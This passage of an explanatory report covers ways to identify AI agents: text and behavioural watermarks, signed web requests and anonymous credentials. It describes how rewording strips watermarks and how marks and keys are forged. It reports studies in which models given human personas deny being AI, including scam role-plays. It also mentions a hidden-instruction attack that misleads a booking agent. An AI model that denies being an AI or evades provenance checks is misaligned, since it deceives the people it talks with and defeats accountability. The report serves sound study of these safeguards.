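It is also unclear how much AI involvement triggers the mark. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that the watermark flags text Claude merely proofread, which the Act exempts. Anthropic replies that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses, so a few corrections may be too few to detect. Detection depends on the length of the text and how heavily Claude edited it.

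Most counterparties cannot check for the watermark. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, along with some companies that must check their own output. Anthropic plans to widen access, but a restaurant owner would not currently qualify. The detector recognises only Claude's watermark, because other providers use different keys and sometimes different methods. Someone who wanted to know whether an email came from any AI would have to check with one provider after another.

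OpenAI followed in October. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations", and OpenAI gives researchers access first. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector catches about 80% of marked 200-token passages when set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake. OpenAI planned to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU within weeks, while developers who use its models through the programming interface could opt in. Many companies build their agents through that interface, so at that point those agents wrote unmarked text unless the developer opted in.

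Google's SynthID also covers images, video and audio, according to United Nations University. Audio matters most for phone calls, but listeners cannot hear the watermark in a synthetic voice, so the phone or the network would need a detector. The second draft of the EU code would have separately required a publicly readable watermark for audio, images and video. Freshfields reports that the final version softened this requirement.

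For files, Anthropic and others attach metadata that follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing software also use. When Claude produces an image, for example, the file includes a small signed note that Claude made or processed it. Any C2PA-aware tool can read and check this note, unlike the text watermark. But converting the file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove the note. It also contains no information about the user, and an agent that books a table usually sends no file to attach the note to.

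### Why most actions have no room for a watermark

A watermark needs output that can vary without affecting the result. Clicks and cursor movements contain no words to vary, and a booking request consists of a restaurant's identifier, a date, a time, a party size and a name, each with one correct value. An agent that changed 19:30 to 19:45 to leave a pattern would book the wrong time, and one that added extra characters might have its request rejected. Anthropic describes the same limit in ordinary text. Only one answer correctly completes "2 + 2 =", which leaves no room for a watermark, and code carries less of the watermark than prose because so much of code has to be exact.

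The model may write a few watermarked sentences while it decides what to do, but they rarely reach whoever the agent is dealing with. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes that Alice bookmarked a post with the tag #TravelInspiration. The software around the model turns this into two commands, one to bookmark and one to tag, and discards the wording. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 24 of 29 commercial agent platforms exposed only the final actions.

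Chan points out that a digital signature does not fit into a watermark either, because it needs more data than current watermarks can invisibly store. He suggests exploring watermarks that point to verification information on an external website, but the text would still have to be long enough to hide the pointer. For web requests he prefers signed metadata, which the next section covers.

### Watermarks in an agent's behaviour

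Since 2025, researchers have tried to hide the mark in what an agent does instead of what it writes. An agent often has several reasonable next steps, such as reading reviews or comparing prices when it shops. A secret key can influence which one it takes first, and a detector with the key can look for the pattern in the agent's log. *Agent Guide* (2025), an early design, makes some of the available behaviours more likely, much as the 2023 text watermark favours some words.

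Interfering with an agent's actions does more damage than interfering with its words. Huang and colleagues tested a watermark of this type on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks described in text, and the agent's success rate fell from 89.5% to 78.8%. In their own design, AgentMark, the agent lists its possible next steps with a probability for each, and keyed randomness is used to pick one. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Claude's text watermark does. With AgentMark, the success rate was 89.3%.

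AgentMark can hide an identifier in an agent's choices, but only slowly. It stored about 1.2 bits per step in ALFWorld and 0.5 in ToolBench, a benchmark in which agents call online services. A common type of digital signature is 512 bits long, so at those rates, storing one would take more than 400 steps in ALFWorld and about 1,000 in ToolBench.

Later designs try to handle damaged logs. If a scheme ties its pattern to step numbers, one missing entry shifts all the later ones, and the detector checks them against the wrong pattern. An and colleagues tie the pattern to the agent's previous three actions, so a gap affects only the entries near it. Their detector compares the score under the real key with the scores under 1,000 random keys. It found the watermark in all nine combinations of three benchmarks and three small models, while Agent Guide's method failed the same test in all nine.

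*TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a reseller that passes off another company's agent as its own and controls the logs. The method puts one mark in the agent's choice of action and another in the number of records that follow each decision, which it adjusts by adding harmless records. Deleting records damages the second mark but largely spares the first, and rewording them does the reverse. The added records lengthened the logs of household tasks by 11 or 12 entries on average, without noticeably lowering the success rate.

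*Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAnchor, which was designed mainly to resist forgery. Its pattern also depends on a new identifier for each session, so what an observer learns from one session should not help with the next.

Detection rates depend heavily on how many choices a task involves:

| | Household tasks | Tool or shopping tasks |
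|---|---|---|
| TRACE by Gao and colleagues, at 1% false positives | Each mark detected in 85–94% of single logs | A single log is not enough; one of the two marks reaches 100% with ten logs pooled |
| AgentAnchor by Rahaman and colleagues, at 0.1% false positives | 47 of 50 single logs | 17 of 30 single logs; all six groups of five |

Gao and colleagues counted 23 to 25 decisions in a household task but only about 1.4 real choices in a ToolBench task. A few choices, like a short text, give the detector too little evidence. Booking a table is probably more like the ToolBench tasks.

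The restaurant could not use these watermarks to identify an agent during the booking, even if detection were perfect. Detection requires the secret key and a log of the agent's steps, and AgentAnchor also requires the probability that the agent gave each option. The restaurant sees only the request. The marks are better suited to a later dispute, when a provider or auditor wants to know whether a log came from a certain company's agent. They identify the agent's owner, but not the principal who gave the instructions.

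The secret key also creates a problem of trust because AgentAnchor uses it both to make and to check the mark, whereas a digital signature uses separate keys. Anyone who can check the mark can therefore produce it for any owner, so Rahaman and colleagues have to assume that every key holder is honest.

### How often marks disappear

Rewording often removes text watermarks. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detection rate falls from about 80% to 17% when a quarter of the words change. *VOW* (2026), which presents a new watermark, reports detection below 10% after another language model reworded the text.

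Tamim and Khan (2026) tested open-source versions of three text watermarks in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*. When the detector had found the mark in the original text, rewording removed it every time for two of the methods and 98.3% of the time for SynthID-Text. The test was harsh, because the texts had only 50 tokens and the detectors missed 70% to 83% of them even before rewording. With γ at 0.25, half the tokens in a text that short would have to be favoured for z to reach 4. Google's production version of SynthID-Text may also do better than the open-source one.

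Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger 2025 evaluation, which Tamim and Khan cite. Detection of SynthID-Text fell from 99.8% to 49.8% after moderate rewording, and a single rewrite by ChatGPT brought detection below 30% for all ten methods.

Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, but argues that the result is then arguably no longer AI-generated. That is fair when a person rewrites the draft by hand, but not when an operator has a second, unmarked model rewrite it, since an AI still chose every word. Operators with something to hide can therefore remove the mark, though honest ones will tend to leave it in place, so a missing watermark is poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

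Behavioural marks survive some changes to the log but not others. AgentAnchor still identified the owner in all ten groups of five household logs after the logs were reworded, but certain direct edits reduced detection to zero.

### Forged marks and false accusations

Watermarks can also be forged, and a false mark can incriminate someone. Rahaman and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which attackers spoofed text watermarks with an average success rate above 80%, for less than $50. They also tested whether someone who had observed 200 marked logs could forge an agent's behaviour. Out of 50 forgeries per design, 17 passed as the claimed owner's work against a design modelled on AgentMark, 9 against one modelled on An and colleagues' method, and one against AgentAnchor with fresh session identifiers. But when the attacker had already seen the same sessions, 44 of 50 passed against AgentAnchor,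 so its protection depends on someone reliably issuing a new identifier each time.

A mark can also point to the wrong provider without intent to deceive. A model trained on another model's watermarked output may learn to reproduce the watermark. Tamim and Khan note that a detector cannot distinguish this from direct generation or deliberate forgery, which makes a positive result hard to use in court.

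A forged log could get an honest company's agent blocked from a marketplace or blamed for fraud. Forgery could also harm individuals. Chan warns that an attacker could mark genuine human messages as AI-generated to undermine trust in them. Suppose a tenant writes a complaint about her landlord, someone circulates a version with a forged watermark, and a detector flags it as probably written by an AI. The tenant cannot easily disprove this, because the watermark contains no account, date or chat that she could show to be false.

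A genuine watermark can also mislead. If an asylum seeker writes a statement in Dari and Claude translates it into English, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every English word. The account is still the asylum seeker's own, but an official who sees only the detector's result might conclude that an AI made it up.

Detectors also make mistakes when no one is trying to fool them. In Tamim and Khan's test, the SynthID-Text detector flagged 10 of 184 human-written passages that a model without a watermark had reworded, including a standard typing-test sentence. Even a much lower error rate produces many false accusations when people wrote most of the texts. Suppose a newspaper checks 10,000 readers' letters of 200 tokens each, and 500 of them are AI-written and watermarked. At the rates reported for OpenAI's detector, it would flag about 400 of the AI-written letters and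 about 95 written by people, so roughly one in five flagged letters would be human-written.

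## What does a signed web request prove?

A signed web request proves that the holder of a particular private key signed it. The holder is usually the company that provides the agent. The signature does not prove whom the agent acts for or that it will behave well. But it is much harder to fake than the user-agent string, which names the program and is the mark that most agents carry now.

The phone version of Google's agent sends a user-agent string that lists an Android handset, Chrome and Safari before "Google-Agent", PPC Land reports. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent running on an ordinary browser engine may identify itself as that browser so that pages display properly, and add its own name so that sites can tell it apart. But the sender writes the string, so anyone can copy Google's, and an operator can delete its agent's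 name.

Websites therefore also check the IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. An address is harder to fake, but *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) points out that blocking one also blocks everyone else who uses it, and that a bot on rented servers loses its reputation when its address changes. In *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases* (2025), Needham and Craig of the BBC estimated that bots made about 23% of requests to the broadcaster's main site, but found the scale hard to assess because identification was so inaccurate.

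### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, are drafting. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 internet standard for signing chosen parts of a web request, and adds rules about what a bot must sign and where a site can find the key. The process has four steps:

1. The provider creates a private key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key at a fixed location on its own website.
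2. For each request, the agent lists the parts it will sign, adds a start and expiry time, and computes a signature with the private key.
3. The site that receives the request reads the provider's address in it and downloads the public key from there, unless it already has a recent copy.
4. The site checks the signature against the listed parts and confirms that it has not expired. It can also check whether it has seen the same signature before.

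Suppose an agent looks for a free table on a restaurant's website. A simplified version of its request might look like this:

```
GET /tables?date=2026-12-12&time=19:30&party=4
Host: restaurant.example
User-Agent: BookingAgent
Signature-Agent: sig="agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@target-uri" "signature-agent");
    created=1796428800; expires=1796428860;
    nonce="k7Qx"; keyid="NFcW"; tag="web-bot-auth"
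Signature: sig=:x9TfB2:
```

| Part of the request | What it does |
|---|---|
| GET and Host | Ask restaurant.example for tables for four at 19:30 on 12 December |
| User-Agent | Names the program, as before; the agent has not signed this line |
| Signature-Agent | Gives the address where the provider publishes its keys (a real request has a full https address) |
| "@method", "@target-uri", "signature-agent" | List the signed parts: the type of request, the full web address including the date and party size, and the provider's address |
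| created and expires | Make the signature valid for 60 seconds from midnight UTC on 5 December 2026, counted in seconds since 1970 |
| nonce | A random value for one use only, so the site can spot a repeat |
| keyid | A fingerprint of the public key, so the site can pick the right one |
| tag | Marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature |
| Signature | The code computed with the private key |

If somebody changed the party size from four to eight, the check would fail. Somebody who copied the whole request could only repeat the same question for a minute, and a site that keeps a record of nonces would reject the repeat.

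Several of these protections are optional. An agent can comply with the draft by signing only the site's name and the provider's address. Anyone who obtains that signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. The draft doesn't require a nonce either. The signature also leaves out the body of a request, where a booking form usually puts its data, unless the agent adds and signs a digest (a short code computed from the body). Encryption normally hides all of this from outsiders, so the main danger is a leaked log or an intermediary that decrypts the traffic.

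A site that checks signatures carelessly can also accept a false name. An attacker could publish a key at its own address, wait for the site to store it, and sign a request with that key while giving OpenAI's address in the request. If the site looks up keys by fingerprint alone, it will find the attacker's key, confirm the signature and attribute the request to OpenAI. The draft therefore requires sites to match the key and the address as a pair.

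Stolen keys are harder to deal with. A provider can remove a stolen key from its website but cannot alert other sites, which may accept the key until their stored copies expire. The sample key list in the draft is valid for a day.

### What the signature leaves open

The restaurant would learn that someone with a key from agents.example signed the request and that nobody had altered the signed parts. If the restaurant recognises the address, this answers the second of its five questions, which provider built the agent. The signature only partly answers the first, whether the restaurant is dealing with an AI, because simple programs such as link checkers can sign requests too. The restaurant would learn nothing about the principal or the agent's authority, and it could identify the instance only if each instance had its own key.

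A site learns very little from an unfamiliar address. Its owner could be a fraudster, and a fraudster who is caught could switch to a new address. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest bots that want sites to recognise them.

They also provide no way to show that a person authorised the request. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on the proposal. The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, puts authenticating the end user out of scope. Beyer (2026), in *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, argues that this gap is general, because existing systems authenticate software without linking it to the human who authorised it or to the limits of that authority.

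In one example in the draft, Alice's agent uses a browser that another company runs remotely, and both sign the request. The site can confirm that the browser forwarded something Alice's agent had signed, but even with both signatures it can't confirm that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. A signature also wouldn't show that an agent had been misled. If hidden instructions on a web page tricked a diner's agent into booking ten tables, all ten requests could carry valid signatures.

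A signed request does not prove that an agent will behave well. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Well-known providers also follow different rules. Search Engine Journal reports that Google-Agent ignores robots.txt, a file in which websites ask bots to avoid certain pages, while the programs that fetch pages for users of ChatGPT and Claude respect it. A site that verified all three would still have to decide whether to allow Google-Agent.

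Signatures do help with accountability. Unlike the secret key behind AgentAnchor's watermark, a public key lets a website check signatures but not forge them. A restaurant's log of signed requests is therefore good evidence against the provider, at least for the parts the agent signed. The provider would then have to find the customer in its own records. Records further down the chain may be poor, because many companies do not tell their own agents apart. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs.

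The Web Bot Auth draft proposes that bots sign every request, which makes the signature a persistent, machine-readable mark. Any website can check it without the kind of secret detector a text watermark needs, but the website's users don't see it. If an agent posts a restaurant review, for example, the signature reaches the review site's server, and readers learn about it only if the site adds a label.

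A site can also use this technique on demand by refusing an unsigned request and asking for a signature, which may have to cover a nonce that the site chooses. If the site doesn't ask, an unsigned request does not show whether its sender is a person, a bot that does not support the standard, or a bot avoiding identification.

### One key for everyone, or one for each user?

Meunier and Major recommend that each automated client have its own key, so that sites can tell clients apart. But they also advise against long-lived unique keys, and warn that a key tied to one person could be used to track that person. They suggest that a key represent a company or a role, such as "news-aggregator-bot".

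If a provider uses one key for all its customers, a restaurant and a clinic that compare their logs learn only that the same provider's agents visited both. This protects the customers' privacy but makes abuse harder to stop. When one customer's agent makes fifty false bookings, the restaurant cannot tell from the signatures which later requests come from the same customer. It can complain to the provider or block all of the provider's agents, including those of customers who did nothing wrong.

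If each user had their own key, the restaurant could block only the culprit. But every site would see the same key fingerprint, so the restaurant and the clinic could compare fingerprints and discover that the same person's agent had visited both. A cookie makes this kind of matching harder because a browser returns it only to the site that set it.

Changing keys regularly limits this tracking only if many users share one address. The draft treats the address as the agent's lasting identifier so that sites can still recognise an agent after its key changes. A user with her own address therefore remains recognisable, and the address may contain her name, as in the draft's example, where Alice's agent signs as agent.alice.example. People who run their own agents from their own domains would have this problem even if they followed the advice about company keys, because each key would still have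 only one user.

An agent could instead use a different key for each site. The restaurant would recognise the agent when it returned, but the clinic could not match the two keys. *HTTP Signature-Key Header* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026) proposes a format that might support this, in which the agent sends a pseudonymous public key in the request. However, the site could not use such a key to find a provider to complain to. Anonymous credentials, covered in a later section, are another way to limit abuse without tracking.

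None of these arrangements hides information that the agent reveals in other ways. An IP address or a login can identify the user regardless of the key, and a restaurant booking usually includes a name.

### Who decides which signatures count?

Anyone with a web domain can publish a key and start signing, but sites do not have to accept the signature. Many sites rely on a company to filter their traffic, and that company's choices can affect a large part of the web. Cloudflare, for example, "manually approves" the services on its list of verified bots, according to its *Bot Traffic Worldwide*. Weiss and colleagues report that Cloudflare also blocks AI training crawlers by default on new domains. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, announced that its web firewall automatically allows verified AI agents.

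Critics fear that small developers will be shut out. At the working group's first meeting, in November 2025, Daniel Gillmor argued that if the contest between sites and evasive bots continues despite signing, the main effect would be a "fast lane for well-resourced providers", according to minutes from the IETF (2025). Alissa Cooper said that commercial companies would be fine and that the group should focus on well-behaved independents with few resources. She also called identity a poor proxy for good behaviour. Mark Nottingham acknowledged a risk of centralisation, because a bot's reputation builds up over time.

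Crawlbase (2026), a scraping company with an interest in the outcome, argues that signed and unsigned requests are already starting to get different levels of access. It points out that Cloudflare added signature checks to its verified bots programme on 1 July 2025, the same day it introduced default blocking and a trial in which crawlers pay for access.

Defenders reply that small developers are worse off under the current system. Dedicated blocks of IP addresses are expensive and take specialist knowledge to set up. Developers who rent cloud servers instead have to rebuild their reputation every time their IP address changes. A signing key costs almost nothing to create and lets a developer keep the same identity on any server. Nottingham's draft describes this as levelling the playing field. A related proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let any developer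 publish an agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate in a standard format.

This reply is convincing about the cost of proving an identity, but a new identity may not be worth much. An unknown developer's key has no history, so a cautious site has little reason to admit it. At the meeting, John Levine compared the problem to email, where systems for judging senders are still imperfect after three decades. Small developers could end up worse off if sites start turning away all unsigned or unfamiliar requests. The working group is chartered to avoid "architectural bottlenecks", but the draft lets each site decide whom to admit.

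### Standardisation and adoption in late 2026

Web Bot Auth is in commercial use but is not yet a finished standard. The IETF chartered the working group on 23 October 2025, with the main specifications due by the end of April 2026. The first meeting went badly enough that the chairs skipped the detailed proposals and went back to discussing what problem the group was trying to solve. In July 2026 the group scheduled 40 minutes each for the signature draft and a rival proposal, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), according to its agenda (IETF, 2026). The group adopted the signature draft on 1 September, four months after the specifications were due.

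Several large companies went ahead without waiting:

- OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*.
- Google signs some of Google-Agent's requests, and Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains how sites can check them. Google added these instructions on 4 May 2026.
- Amazon's AgentCore Browser, a tool for companies that build agents, signs by default, according to Lumar.
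- Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which run or protect other companies' websites, verify signatures, Lumar also reports.
- Shopify announced in May 2026 that signed bots could qualify for higher rate limits, according to CHEQ, a company that sells bot detection.

Akamai says that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay share Web Bot Auth's goal of making automated interactions verifiable. It also says that Web Bot Auth can work alongside AP2, a protocol for payments by agents. Purchases need some addition of this kind because a Web Bot Auth signature cannot prove that the cardholder approved the payment, which a shop needs to know.

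Most web requests still carry no signature, as Meunier and Major acknowledge. How widely agents sign their requests will depend a lot on Meta, since its agent Muse sent most of the agent requests in HUMAN Security's October data. Akamai lists Meta among the companies it is working with to promote the new standards, but this does not establish that Muse signs its requests.

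## Is it enough that an agent answers truthfully when asked?

Dave Strauss used the simplest form of on-demand verification when he asked his caller whether it was a bot and relied on the reply. This worked because he was already suspicious and the agent told the truth. Often one of these conditions is missing, since most people never ask and many AI models deny being an AI once a company has given them a human persona. Even when a real person truthfully answers "no", the listener can't tell that answer from an AI's false denial.

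### The case for answering on request

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for the rule in *Disclosure by Design*. They propose that a model plainly say it is an AI whenever a user directly asks, regardless of the role it is playing or the product it is part of.

Asking an agent whether it is an AI takes a few seconds and needs no equipment. One alternative is a label such as "AI assistant", but a company can leave the label out of its product, and a phone call has no screen to show it on. Another is a watermark or signed metadata, but checking these takes special tools, and detecting synthetic speech during a live call is still an unsolved problem.

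The rule covers only some questions. It applies to "Are you human?" because no system can truthfully be both a human and an AI. It doesn't apply to "Are you my girlfriend?" or "Are you a woman?", since Gausen and colleagues regard these as roles that an AI can play, or to "What was your childhood like?", which only implies a human past. But if someone in the middle of a role-play asks "You're still an AI, right?", the model must step out of character and say so, and can then carry on with the story. Because the model only has to do this when asked, people who enjoy the fiction aren't constantly reminded that they're talking to an AI.

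Gausen and colleagues also considered a universal safe phrase, such as "AI alert", that would always trigger disclosure. They rejected it because people would have to know the phrase, it would work poorly for non-English speakers, and anyone who wanted to disable it would know what to train a model to ignore.

### How often models tell the truth

To find out whether models already behave this way, Gausen and colleagues asked six models 20 versions of the question in text: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2, Qwen3 and Hume's EVI. They also tested GPT-4o and EVI by voice. Each conversation began with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally can't see. With 35 system prompts and ten repeats of each combination, each model answered 7,000 times in text.

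They sorted the answers into three groups: explicit disclosure ("I'm an AI"), ambiguous replies ("I don't really 'identify' as anything") and claims to be human ("I'm Marcus—just a regular guy"). Only explicit disclosure counted as a success.

| What the system prompt told the model | How often it disclosed in text |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost 100% for most models, but far less for EVI |
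| Be a particular person, such as a 20-year-old called Jane | Under 50% for most models |
| Be Jane and never break character | Lower still |
| Be Jane and never say you are an AI | Under 1.5% for every model |

The second row matters most for ordinary businesses. A company may give its phone agent a name and an age only to make it sound friendly, but that can be enough to make the agent deny being an AI. Agents with longer persona descriptions disclosed even less often. Voice made no consistent difference. GPT-4o disclosed more often by voice than in text, while EVI's results were mixed.

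The result in the last row weakens part of the argument for the rule. Gausen and colleagues describe disclosure built into a model as the only mechanism that a company building on the model cannot remove on its own, but one sentence in the system prompt removed it almost completely. They acknowledge that current models fall short, and suggest training models to treat disclosure as a constraint that no system prompt can override, or adding filters that catch evasive answers.

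*RealityTest* (2026), a larger follow-up from the same group, used questions that people had actually written or spoken, in five languages. It gave 17 text models and six speech models roles such as bank representative or AI companion, with no instruction about disclosure. When people asked directly, the rate at which models disclosed that they were AI ranged from 8% (Mistral Large) to 92% (Claude Haiku 4.5) in text, and from 10% to 57% in speech. GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and its successor GPT-5.1 86%, so a provider can evidently improve a great deal. Across all answers, models disclosed that they were AI in 45%, claimed to be human in 35% and were evasive in 20%.

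The wording of the question affected the answer more than the model did. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI only about 40% of the time in response to the least effective phrasings, all of which were direct questions. Someone who gets an unclear reply may therefore do better to ask again in different words.

Scam settings produced some of the worst results. Models playing a part in a financial scam disclosed that they were AI 23% of the time in text and 13% in speech. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 a human persona and asked each model five direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. The models did not disclose that they were AI in any of the 300 answers.

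Instructing a model to be truthful helps if nobody has told it to lie. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) had sixteen open-weight models play a neurosurgeon and asked how they had acquired their expertise. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. Gausen and colleagues tried a similar sentence on GPT-4o and EVI. When the prompt also told the model to hide that it was an AI, disclosure stayed below 25% and was often zero.

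A model can disclose that it is an AI far less often than its provider's policy requires. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing a persona. A user can waive this by asking for a role-play, but the operator (the business that deploys Claude) cannot. In *RealityTest*, however, Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed close to 90% of the time when it had no role and less than 5% when the system prompt included "Never say you are AI". That instruction came from the operator's side, so the role-play exception does not explain the result. Providers have since released newer models, which may disclose more often.

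### People have to suspect an AI before they ask

People can no longer count on noticing an AI in a text conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes and then pick the human. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it 73% of the time, more often than the real person.

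Voices were easier to judge, at least in early 2026. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified 84% of spoken human–machine dialogues. But they misjudged about 30% of the dialogues between two humans, so a suspicious listener will accuse a fair number of real people. Speech systems have kept improving, and these judges all knew that an AI might be present, whereas a waiter answering the phone on a busy Friday is not looking for one. Gausen and colleagues point to kidnapping scams in which the caller clones a relative's voice and a frightened parent is unlikely to wonder about AI.

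Even suspicious people often don't ask outright. For *RealityTest*, 784 people in 49 countries read or heard the end of a conversation and gave the next thing they would say to find out whether they were dealing with an AI. Only 31% of their replies asked this directly. Another 18% asked about the other party's life ("Are you married?"), 11% requested something an AI might be unable to do, such as a video call, and 3% tried a trick such as "ignore all previous instructions". The remaining 37% did not probe. People were especially reluctant to ask directly in dating scenarios, presumably because the question would insult a real match.

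Gausen and colleagues' scheme has a gap. A model asked "Are you married?" doesn't have to disclose that it is an AI, although the person may be asking because they suspect it is one. The European Commission's guidelines are broader, since they also require disclosure when the conversation suggests that the person is confused.

The number of people who learn they are talking to an AI agent depends on how many ask, as well as on how often agents answer truthfully. Suppose, hypothetically, that agents phone 1,000 people, 10% of them ask, and 90% of those who ask get a true answer. Then 90 people learn the truth and 910 do not.

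| Share who ask | Share of true answers | Learn the truth | Get a false or evasive answer | Never ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 10% | 100% | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| 20% | 90% | 180 | 20 | 800 |
| 31% | 90% | 279 | 31 | 690 |
| 31% | 40% | 124 | 186 | 690 |
| 100% | 5% | 50 | 950 | 0 |

Compared with the first row, making every agent perfectly truthful helps only ten more people, while doubling the share who ask helps 90 more. So for honest companies with good models, the main problem is that too few people ask. The 31% in the fourth and fifth rows is the rate of direct questions in *RealityTest*, which is probably higher than in ordinary use because participants were told to find out whether they were talking to an AI. The 40% is roughly the average disclosure rate in customer service across the text models in the same study.

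The last row represents an operator who tells the agent to lie. Public campaigns urging people to ask would do little good in this case and might do harm, because 950 people would get a false or evasive answer, and some of them would trust the caller more than if they had not asked.

A spoken notice at the start of each call would reach nearly all 1,000 people if the agents gave it, but businesses have a reason to avoid that. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a field experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform, in which disclosing that the caller was a chatbot cut response rates by about 11%. A company that discloses only on request loses fewer responses, mainly because most people never learn that the caller is an AI.

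### The caller who said he was not a robot

In the best-known case of an AI supposedly denying what it is, the caller was a human telling the truth. In May 2019, reporters had Google Duplex phone restaurants in Albany, California. The caller to Lao Thai Kitchen had an Irish accent and, when asked whether he was a robot, laughed and said no. Google confirmed that he was a man working in a call centre, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019). Stanford HAI mistakenly cited the call as a deception by Duplex when it proposed the shibboleth rule.

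Human callers made three of the reporters' four successful bookings. Duplex made the fourth, and began the call by introducing itself as Google's automated booking service. Popular Science's *This is what it’s like to speak with Google’s reservation-making AI service* describes a 2018 press demonstration where a reporter asked Duplex whether it was a human or a computer, and it truthfully replied that it was an automated Google service. By then Google had promised that Duplex would announce itself, after critics objected that it hadn't done so in its first public demonstrations.

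The Albany call shows why a spoken answer is weak evidence. The waiter who took the call had no way to tell a person's truthful "no" from a machine's false one, and only Google could settle the matter from its own records.

A truthful answer can also stop being true during a call. Google said that a human stepped in during about 15% of the Duplex calls that started with the automated system. A restaurant owner who asks at the start could be told correctly that the caller is automated, then be talking to a person a minute later.

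### Why the rule is still worth having

Answering truthfully requires no keys, registry or special software, and it works on an old landline. It also protects privacy, because a plain "yes" reveals nothing about the principal. A diner may still lose a table, as Strauss's caller did, but only if the restaurant cares enough to ask.

The rule also still works when the interface changes. If a company connects a chat model to a phone line, the label on the chat window disappears, but a model trained to answer truthfully should still do so. This protects people much better against careless companies than against dishonest ones, because current models readily follow instructions to lie.

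Above all, the rule makes deception easier to prove. If an agent says nothing about what it is, a prosecutor has to argue about the impression the call gave. A recorded "No, I'm a real person" is a specific false statement, and a system prompt containing an instruction to say it would be strong evidence of intent. That could help prove part of the intent California's bot law requires. Evasive replies are harder to pursue, so a useful rule has to require a plain answer, as Gausen and colleagues do.

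Even with a recording of the call, someone would still have to establish that an AI was speaking, probably from the provider's records or a watermark in the audio. The recording is also of little use to a victim who can't find out who made the call. Regulators can avoid both problems by testing products that are on sale. *RealityTest*'s written questions and code are public, so an authority could put hundreds of real phrasings of the question to a booking agent before anyone complains.

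## How can an agent answer a challenge without being tracked?

An agent can use an anonymous credential to prove that a trusted issuer has vouched for it, without revealing who it is or letting websites link one use of the credential to another. The basic cryptography dates from the 1980s and now takes a few milliseconds to run. Much harder problems are shutting out an abusive agent that nobody can recognise, deciding who may unmask one, and stopping websites from asking for more information than they need.

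### Why an ordinary challenge leaves a trail

In an ordinary challenge, an agent signs a new random number and shows a credential. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind in *AgentDID* for agents that deal with each other. A public blockchain (a shared record that no single company controls) stores each agent's own identifier and public keys. Issuers sign credentials about that identifier, which state, for example, which model the agent runs on and which tools it can use. To check the model, the issuer gives the agent a new prompt and looks for the model's watermark in the answer, so the method needs a watermark that outsiders can detect.

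When one agent challenges another, it looks up the other agent's identifier on the blockchain to find the public key for checking the signature. It also confirms that each credential comes from an issuer it trusts, applies to that identifier and has not expired.

A credential from last month can't show whether the agent is working properly now. AgentDID therefore adds a small test task, such as summarising a text and using two tools. It can also compare short codes computed from the conversation so far to check whether the other agent has lost track of it.

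Registering an identifier took about 15 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 at average prices for the year to November 2025. The identity check took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain, and the whole procedure took about 13.5 seconds. Those times are acceptable before two agents negotiate a contract, but slow for an agent looking at ten restaurants' menus.

The fixed identifier is a bigger problem for privacy, because websites can use it to match their logs, just as they could with a separate signing key for each user. If a diner's agent books a table in her name and later asks a clinic the price of a test, the restaurant and the clinic can together work out who asked, even if each credential revealed only one harmless fact. Xu and colleagues leave privacy to future work. The agent could register a new identifier for every site, an idea discussed in a later section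 on registries. In AgentDID, however, identifiers for 100 sites would cost $88, and an issuer that signed credentials for all of them could still connect them.

### How an issuer signs something it cannot see

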